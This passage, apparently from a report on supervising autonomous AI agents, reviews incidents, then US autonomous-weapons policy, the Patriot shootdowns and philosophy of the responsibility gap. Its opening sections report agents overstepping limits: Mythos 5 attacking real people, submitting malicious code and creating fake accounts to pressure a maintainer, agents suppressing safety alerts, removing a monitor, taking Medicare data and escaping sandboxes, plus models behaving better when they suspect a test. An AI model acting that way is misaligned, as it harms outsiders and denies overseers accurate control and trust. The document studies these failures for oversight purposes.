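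AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, as Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Anthropic later called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

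AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, within three days of its start, and published a report a week later. That was much faster than in the Medicare or Philadelphia cases, but too late to prevent the attempts. AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and began adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls. Martin said bluntly, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told Scientific American that the experiment was good science but should have had suitable monitoring from the start.

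In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study published in October, AISI replayed the scenario with different information. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked it separately, the model often said that an attack would be harmful. Operators therefore cannot take a model's good answers about ethics as a sign that it will hold back during a task.

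This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement about a live host ended Mythos 5's attempts by the original route. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, so a live host contradicted the premise of the exercise. AISI had allowed internet access, so the involvement of a real person didn't conflict with anything the agent's plan depended on. Neither study tested this explanation.

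### Do newer models overstep less?

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and Anthropic's own tests showed a similar improvement. In Anthropic's imitation of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In November, Help Net Security reported on a different Anthropic test, which put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

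That is a substantial drop, of more than 90%. But newer models also more often suspect that they are being tested, so part of the improvement could come from models behaving better because they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In an AISI test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

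A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, but one that suspects a hacking exercise may attack more readily. In Anthropic's imitation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The test scores don't show how an agent in a hospital at night would behave if it saw a real intrusion that looked much like an exercise.

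### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Assignment | What the agent got wrong | Who noticed, and when | When outsiders heard | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents reported in July | Narrow goal, free choice of method | Treated real systems as part of an exercise | Anthropic, after up to about 3 months | 3 days after discovery | Live monitors that can block actions |
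| Anthropic, January | Narrow goal, free choice of method | Attacked real systems when it could not abort | Anthropic, after about 7 months | August or later | A wider search of transcripts |
| OpenAI, suppressed alerts | Specified task | Applied a ban on messages to safety alerts | OpenAI, within 17 days | 17 days after the event | Stricter review of agents' actions |
| OpenAI, removed monitor | Specified task | Treated a reference program as permission | OpenAI, on 6 October | 14 days after discovery | As above |
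| Medicare portal | Broad aim | Took data it had no right to | OpenAI, after at most 54 days | 83 days after the breach | Government taskforce and review |
| Philadelphia police site | Broad aim | Used a live service for practice | Anthropic, by 7 October | 81 days after the tip | No live internet in internal evaluations |
| AISI's July test | Narrow goal, free choice of method | Attacked people outside the test network | AISI, within 3 days | Public report a week later | Real-time monitoring, tighter network controls |

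Only two of the seven cases, Medicare and Philadelphia, involved agents with broad aims. The capture-the-flag agents had to find one piece of data but could choose how, and OpenAI's engineering agents had specific jobs with explicit restrictions. So a narrow task doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its authority. These counts don't show that broad aims are safer, because narrow tasks are tested and checked so heavily. AI companies run huge numbers of narrow tests because they can score them automatically, and they search the transcripts for problems.

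The record of these cases is very selective. Most surfaced because somebody reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face breach, so the cluster of disclosures between July and October partly reflects increased searching. Nearly all involved AI companies or a government institute, which keep searchable transcripts. A hospital or a small firm might never learn that its agent had done the same.

A company may also know about an incident and not disclose it. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted a German wiki, but only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

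In most of the cases in the table, people found the problem by reviewing past events. But an automated alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the stolen Hugging Face credentials. The Next Web therefore went too far when it concluded from the wiki case and Anthropic's review that audits and outside researchers had found the two companies' breakouts and automated detection had found none.

These cases show that agents can make each of these mistakes, and that their operators often took weeks or months to notice. We can't tell from them how often agents overstep, or which company's agents do it most. Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,500 and AISI's rate of one in 12 come from different tasks, models and levels of internet access. A company that searches harder for incidents and publishes more of them will also look worse than one that does neither.

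## How do armed forces supervise autonomous systems?

For decades, armed forces have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves. Some ships' guns and missile-defence batteries have automatic modes because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond. The United States has published detailed rules for such weapons, but those rules barely cover its newer AI agents, which mostly plan, analyse and advise.

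### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let both the commander and the operator exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Here, "operator" means the person at the controls, not the organisation that deploys the system.

This rule doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander can also exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording, which CNAS (2023) called a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a long-range missile, but it gives a reviewer little basis for finding that a particular weapon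 breaks the rule.

The definitions are more precise:

| Category | What the weapon does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person selected | Selects the targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets once activated | Can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets once activated | Decides whether, when and where to activate it |

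A "specific target group" might be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it can't be a model of tank. So a missile sent against that formation is semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous.

An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or break off or request more input. Its controls must show the crew what it is doing and how to switch it off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before the forces start using them. Both groups check the legal review, the testing and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The second group also checks that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires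 a new review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a congressional text that would require the secretary to give notice of such waivers. When the 2023 version of the directive came out, Breaking Defense reported that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

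### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, since they have little time to act and usually aim at objects, not people. But the best-known failure of supervision involved one such weapon, the Patriot air-defence system, which tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, nine years before the directive, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

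The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the British accident board, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery checked for a friendly identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired.

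The board found that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were much too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have. The crew had trained on generic threats and had not practised spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

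On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby as a precaution, and an officer ordered them to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

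In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot a success against ballistic missiles because the batteries had engaged all nine that threatened defended areas. But it found that the identification systems worked poorly and that batteries had too little information from the rest of the air-defence network. Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board recommended more human involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

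Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft were fairly rare, but they were serious partly because the system had so few missiles to engage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two of them, or roughly one per 20,500 sorties. The rate per encounter was higher, because many sorties went nowhere near a battery. Patriot had only nine ballistic missiles to engage, so the two aircraft made up 18% of its 11 targets.

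### When a person can only veto

The Tornado's crew died even though human operators made the final decision to fire. The operators' display showed them the computer's conclusion, and the missing identification signal was consistent with both a missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They could refuse to fire, but they had almost no evidence on which to base a refusal, and a wrong refusal could have killed them. Automation bias may have contributed, but perfectly attentive operators would have faced a similar problem.

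Human supervision in the F/A-18 case was closer to a pure veto. In automatic mode, a weapon fires unless somebody stops it, so hesitation or confusion has the same effect as consent. If firing required approval, the same hesitation would leave the missile on its launcher. The standby setting had been a separate safeguard, but an order to prepare the launchers removed it, perhaps without the people involved realising that it was the last delay before firing.

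A person who can only veto the system's decisions therefore needs information besides the machine's own classification, and enough time to use it. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would provide neither. A data link to other radars might have helped, as might a rule that lets the system fire automatically at fast ballistic missiles but requires approval for anything that could be an aircraft. That rule would not have saved Lieutenant White, however, because the computer had classified the false track as a missile.

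### From a class of target to a broad mission

Patriot made terrible mistakes, but its job was narrow. It could only launch interceptors at flying objects within its range. If a commander instead told an AI agent to weaken the enemy's air defences in a province, the agent might propose striking a radar, disabling the power station that supplies it or breaking into the network of the company that maintains it.

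| | Automatic missile defence | Agent with a broad mission |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Objects whose flight matches programmed criteria | Anything the agent judges to support the air defences |
| Methods | One family of interceptors | Strikes, hacking, deception or a combination |
| Testing | Engineers can run many kinds of flight path through it | Nobody can list the plans it might produce |
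| Likely error | It mistakes an aircraft for a missile | It correctly identifies a power station but overlooks the hospital that depends on it |
| What the supervisor needs | The object's identity and path | The agent's reasons, its intelligence and the likely civilian effects |

The supervisor of a missile battery has less time to decide than the supervisor of an AI agent, but faces a much simpler question. The agent's supervisor may have days and still approve a bad plan, because the agent can choose the wrong target even when it describes every object in the plan accurately.

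Directive 3000.09 may not apply to this agent. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. An army could therefore run version B of the hospital's agent on its own network without the senior review that the directive requires. It could also skip that review for an agent that attacks someone else's network, or one that only plans a campaign or analyses intelligence. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive also does not bind the CIA or cover law enforcement and border control.

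The directive's definition of "semi-autonomous" leaves another gap. A weapon qualifies even if software finds, tracks and prioritises possible targets, as long as a person controls which ones to attack. The definition sets no minimum time or standard of evidence for that choice. If the software proposes 80 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 45 seconds for each, less than the Patriot crew had.

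CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, meaning the drone or missile and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring the most consequential agents under weapons review, but it wouldn't cover an AI agent that ranks people by suspicion for intelligence purposes if an officer or another system later picks targets from the ranking. The law of war and other military rules apply whether or not the directive does, but they don't specify how to supervise an agent.

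### US military agents in 2026

The Pentagon has gone well beyond the planning experiment Thunderforge. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" force. The memorandum includes seven priority projects and a "model parity" requirement, which aims to get the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of their public release. One of the projects, Agent Network, is developing agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

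NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that US forces used AI-powered systems in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Their use does not mean agents chose the targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the Pentagon directive's categories with one another and with "agentic warfare", a loose term that can cover anything from a planning assistant to an armed drone.

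*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Its approved mission focuses on building and sustaining unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and the published wording does not mention supervision.

In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and standard testing methods. These could fill some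 of the gaps in Directive 3000.09, though outsiders won't be able to read all of them.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, with annual reviews after that. Public sources do not clearly show whether the Pentagon met this deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire, and that an adversary might trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He also asked about protections for targeting advice from AI, where the 2023 text is weakest.

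Little is public about how supervision works in practice. DefenseScoop says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. To judge the supervision of an agent such as a campaign planner, an outsider would want to know how many of its recommendations officers reject, how long they spend on each and whether anyone plants bad recommendations to test the officers.

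The 30-day rule makes such tests more urgent, because officers who have learned where one model tends to fail may have to supervise its successor a few months later. Under the 2023 directive, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithm would require a new senior review. A planning agent that the directive doesn't cover gets no such review unless another policy requires one.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

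Companies that supply models can also limit their use by contract, which led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* traces the dispute to Hegseth's January instruction that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

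Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary for defence. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

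The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for such decisions. Commanders also need to know that a tool will keep working during an operation.

Courts have so far split over two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals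 court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make military policy, but "any lawful use" offers less protection than it may seem to, because the directive's limits on autonomous weapons are department policy, which the department can rewrite or waive. Anthropic's judgment about reliability also deserves weight, since a developer knows a good deal about how its models fail. A commander could accept that judgment without giving the company a say over operations.

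NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A Council on Foreign Relations article interprets the memorandum as a way to manage dependence on technology that the government does not own. The rule prevents a supplier from cutting off a unit in combat. It also prevents a developer who discovers a dangerous fault from switching the model off or correcting it without that approval, so the military needs people who can quickly assess the developer's warning and act on it.

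### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

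The main positions going into that conference were far apart:

| Position | Prominent supporters | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A binding treaty with bans and limits | Austria, Brazil, Pakistan | Machines should not decide to kill people, and voluntary rules are too weak |
| A ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, with regulation of the rest | France, Germany | Some autonomy is useful and lawful under human control |
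| A ban on a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons | China | Only weapons with features such as full autonomy and no means of termination need a ban |
| No new binding treaty | United States, Russia, India, Israel | Existing law is enough, or a treaty would be premature |

China's position is weaker than it sounds, because few armies would want a weapon that nobody could stop. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the rest by type of target, area and duration. These limits resemble the design requirements in Directive 3000.09, so the Red Cross and Washington disagree partly about whether to make such limits binding on everyone.

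Support for regulating autonomous weapons is broad outside Geneva. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks in New York. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, and that some US defence leaders think the United States may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do.

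Speed is the strongest argument for autonomy. A person cannot approve each interception when many missiles arrive together, or authorise the actions of a drone that has lost its radio link. This makes a good case for automatic missile defence, but a weaker one for attacks that a commander can plan hours ahead, where the time saved may not be worth the loss of human judgment.

Another argument is that machines may make fewer mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot need not fire out of fear, because it can be sacrificed. The Tornado case gives this some support, since a battery with no crew to protect could have waited longer before firing. But in the same case, software mistook the Tornado for a missile.

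*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a similar human error. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos's snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio traffic all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his platoon to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend, he would leave the decision to kill to a person. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as high altitude or the open ocean. Both Patriot shootdowns happened in the air, which is a reason for caution even in those settings.

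## Who is responsible for an action that no person chose?

The Patriot crew, the officer who readied the launchers, and the engineers who wrote the software all helped cause Lieutenant White's death in 2003, but none of them chose it. An AI agent with an open-ended objective picks its own subgoals and methods, so it can also cause harm in civilian life that no person chose.

Suppose that in week ten of version B, one of the hospital's walk-in clinics moves into a community hall while builders repair its usual rooms. A technician connects the clinic's computers to the hospital through a single office laptop and emails the network team about it, but nobody updates the agent's list of machines. At nine on Saturday evening, the agent notices the laptop sending far more traffic than an office laptop should, which could mean an intruder controls it. The agent isolates the laptop for 30 minutes,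 which the authorisation record allows, and the whole clinic goes offline.

The night analyst gets an alert but is busy with other alerts. After half an hour the agent asks to repeat the isolation, and the network manager approves the request on his phone in 20 seconds. The clinic is offline for an hour in total. During that hour, a blood result that calls for urgent treatment does not reach the doctor, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

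Somebody who asks who is responsible for this could mean several things:

- Who caused the harm? This is a question of fact and implies no fault, since a falling branch can cause an injury.
- Who is to blame? Blame requires that a person did something wrong, or failed to do something, and had a fair chance to do better.
- Who had a duty to prevent it? Such a duty comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong.
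- Who has a duty to repair it? Repair includes explaining, apologising, paying and fixing the cause. It can fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as the parents of a toddler who breaks a neighbour's window.

Much of the argument about responsibility for autonomous machines is about who is to blame, but people often write as though answering that question also answered the other questions about responsibility.

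### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and starts from the usual rule for machines. We hold the operator responsible if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual matters morally because the operator learns from it what the machine will do, and so takes over control from the manufacturer.

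Machines that learn don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and its manufacturer could not have predicted it. The general argument runs as follows:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
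2. A machine that learns while it works follows rules that neither its manufacturer nor its operator wrote, so neither can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Supervision cannot restore this control when the machine has better information than the supervisor or works too fast.
4. Therefore, for some of the harm these machines do, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

Matthias considers giving up such machines unrealistic, and he wants morality and law to find some way of dealing with the gap.

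Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a harsher conclusion about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whom to try instead:

1. A war can be just only if there is somebody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
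2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because a system that chooses for itself can depart from what they intended.
3. The commander is not responsible, because he did not control which targets the weapon chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

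The first premise expresses a minimum of respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders don't fully control them, but too little understanding to be held responsible. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where the officer who fires takes responsibility for a shell that lands off target. His argument applies only once a weapon really chooses its own targets, and he admits he can't say exactly when that happens.

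### What an open-ended objective changes

The instruction for version A specifies what the agent should do. If the agent patches a listed server and the pharmacy's software stops working, the hospital asked for that patch. If the agent patches a server that isn't on the list, something in the product has failed. The old rule covers both cases fairly well.

No one can tell from the objective "Keep intruders out" what the agent will do. The agent was not instructed to isolate the clinic's laptop, and it did not malfunction when it did so, so the rule does not cover the case. A broad aim therefore strengthens Matthias's second premise and Sparrow's third, since the operator chose neither the subgoal nor the method. The notes the agent has saved over ten weeks may be enough to make its behaviour hard to predict, even if it never retrains itself.

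An open-ended objective doesn't support Matthias's first premise, at least if the premise is about control over each particular act. It also makes the hospital answerable for the decision to give the agent a broad aim and the power to isolate laptops, which somebody had weeks to think about. As the aim gets broader, people control less of what the agent does, and the decision to set the aim matters more.

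### Responsibility for taking the risk

Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway is to blame if he kills a driver, even though he didn't choose which car to hit and may have hoped to miss them all, because he controlled whether there was a risk. Several philosophers use this kind of reasoning against the idea of a responsibility gap. The hospital's chief information officer, who owns the objective, could have predicted that the agent would sooner or later isolate a machine that patients depended on, even though she could not have predicted that it would cut off this clinic on this Saturday.

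Sparrow reports that armed forces favour holding the commanding officer responsible for what their own weapons do. He objects that this treats a weapon that selects targets like a badly aimed shell, and that an officer might be punished for killings he did not control. Matthias makes the related objection that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, does not help decide who is responsible when one of them fails.

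Both objections are much weaker if the officer is held responsible for the risk he took, rather than for the killing as though he had ordered it. The statistic then becomes relevant. Suppose the hospital's tests suggested that one isolation in 200 would interrupt patient care, and the agent carries out 100 isolations in 90 days. The chance of at least one interruption is about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). Anyone who accepted those odds cannot call the first interruption unforeseeable. They may still have been right to accept them if the agent was likely to prevent something worse. In that case they owe the patient an explanation, and probably an apology, but don't deserve blame.

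Sparrow could reply that responsibility for taking a risk is not enough in war, because the dead are owed someone who is responsible for their deaths. But artillery officers also take a risk, since wind can blow a shell off course, and he accepts their responsibility for that risk as sufficient. He would need to show why a machine's choice breaks the link between a person's decision and the resulting deaths when the wind does not.

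Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that these machines do not act alone. He compares them to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so we hold the adult responsible. A military robot similarly pursues goals that officers set, and they can stop using it if they dislike the results. Nyholm suggests finding the responsible people by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works.

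At the hospital, these questions have different answers. The chief information officer set the goal, the analyst could stop the agent, and the developer understands the model best. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, makes this objection with a self-driving car, whose owner picks the destination while the manufacturer's software picks the route. The owner and the manufacturer are not really working together, so identifying them doesn't settle how to divide responsibility for a crash. Nyholm admits such cases are hard. His argument gives good reason to think some people are responsible, but doesn't establish who is responsible for what.

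Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. On his view, holding people responsible is a flexible practice that takes several forms, not all of which require control over each act. This fits the duties to prevent and repair harm. A hospital can owe a patient an explanation for something that no member of staff controlled, such as a lift breaking down.

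People can also take on responsibility deliberately. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever autonomous robots do. If the hospital's director did this for version B, the patient's family would know whom to ask. But her agreement could only create duties to explain and repair, and wouldn't make her guilty of a lapse she didn't commit.

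There may then be nobody who deserves as much blame as the family feels somebody should. De Jong discusses this problem using the philosopher John Danaher's term "retribution gap", a desire to punish that has no appropriate target. The gap is a real problem for the family, but blaming someone more than they deserve would be worse. Accidents that don't involve an AI agent can also be nobody's fault.

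### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what kind of control people must keep to remain responsible. They argue that having a person in the loop is not sufficient, because that person may lack the information or options to make a difference. It also isn't strictly necessary, since people can control a system from a distance and through earlier decisions. They set two conditions instead.

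Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the right facts. One program seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but it was checking for snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

To test for tracking, we consider what the system would do if the facts were different. Here, the test is whether the agent would leave a laptop connected if a clinic depended on it. A clinic did depend on this one, and the agent isolated it anyway. The agent was tracking the volume of traffic, which is usually high during an intrusion. It had done well for nine weeks because no ordinary laptop had carried a clinic's traffic in that time.

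A three-month objective makes tracking harder because the relevant reasons change. When the chief information officer signed the record, there was no clinic in the community hall. The agent would have needed a way to learn about the move, such as a live list of clinics, and an instruction to ask when a machine's role had changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest changing the environment so that difficult cases don't arise, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. The hospital could put every clinic, including those in temporary rooms, on a separate network that the agent cannot touch.

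The condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track, or how reliably. The security team has reason to isolate a suspicious machine quickly, while the clinic's doctors have reason to keep it running. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about this. The hospital therefore has to settle the question in the objective, and the recorded objective puts clinical systems first.

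The tracing condition requires at least one person who helped design or deploy the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold her to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive.

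The same person needs to meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets both parts, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone acted in good faith. The hospital could easily end up in this position. The developer's engineers may know that the agent identifies machines from a list and from their traffic, but assume that customers keep the list up to date. The chief information officer may know that she answers for the agent, but think that it can recognise a clinic.

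The developer and the hospital can close this gap before the agent starts. The developer should explain the agent's limits in terms that a hospital manager can check. The chief information officer should predict what the agent will do when it encounters an office laptop with an unusual clinical use, then watch a test of that case. If her prediction is wrong, she isn't ready to sign. She would need to repeat the exercise during the 90 days, because a correct understanding in week one may be out of date by week ten.

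Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, which is why he is clearly to blame.

### Blame for the nearest person

An investigator who opens the log after the clinic's outage will first find that the night analyst received an alert at nine o'clock and did nothing for an hour. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation, in which the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they barely controlled. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

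The log does not show whether the analyst had a fair chance to catch the problem. If she received 40 alerts in that hour, she had an average of 90 seconds for each. This one described an ordinary laptop and a routine action. Blaming her would be unfair, and it would leave the staffing, the list of machines and the wording of the alert unchanged, so the next analyst would probably make the same mistake.

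Senior people can also use the machine to avoid blame. The 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* warns that leaders may treat machine outputs as "moral insulation", so that violence feels technically authorised and not like their own act. A hospital manager who says that the system flagged the laptop is doing something similar on a smaller scale. A manager can blame both the agent for the decision and the analyst for failing to catch it.

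Even an honest investigation may run into the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is difficult to say who is responsible. The technician chose a makeshift connection, the network team didn't act on his email, and the alert lacked the information that mattered. De Jong sees two difficulties. Investigators must work out who did what across organisations with no common hierarchy, and the small shares of blame may not add up to the amount the harm seems to deserve.

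The first difficulty is serious, and good records help with it. The second arises only if a serious harm must come with a matching amount of blame, which seems wrong. Several people can make small mistakes that happen to combine into a disaster, and each deserves blame only for a small mistake. The hospital still owes the patient full repair, however little blame each person deserves, because her injury is just as bad when ten people contributed to it.

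### Who should own what?

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) approaches these problems through collective responsibility and institutional design. He would prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop, but thinks some weapons with a human on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. The practical question for an organisation is who holds each duty before anything goes wrong.

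Raftari proposes four roles for tests of AI hacking ability. A programme owner at the developer is responsible for the test as a whole, and an environment owner at the evaluator is responsible for the systems it runs on. A security lead checks the containment and has the authority to stop the test, while an incident lead handles notification, evidence and repair. Small teams can combine the roles as long as the duties stay explicit. The hospital's record already lists similar owners. It should also list a senior clinician who shares ownership of the goal, and an owner for monitoring as a whole, which Raftari's scheme does not assign to anyone.

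| Duty | Owner at the hospital | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chief information officer, with a senior clinician | The goal weighs security against patient care |
| Environment | Network manager | His team hears first when machines move |
| Monitoring | Security lead | She can change staffing and alert settings, which the analyst cannot |
| Stop authority | Night analyst, with the security lead as backup | The analyst is awake and has the control in front of her |
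| Notification | Incident lead | This person has no earlier decision to defend |

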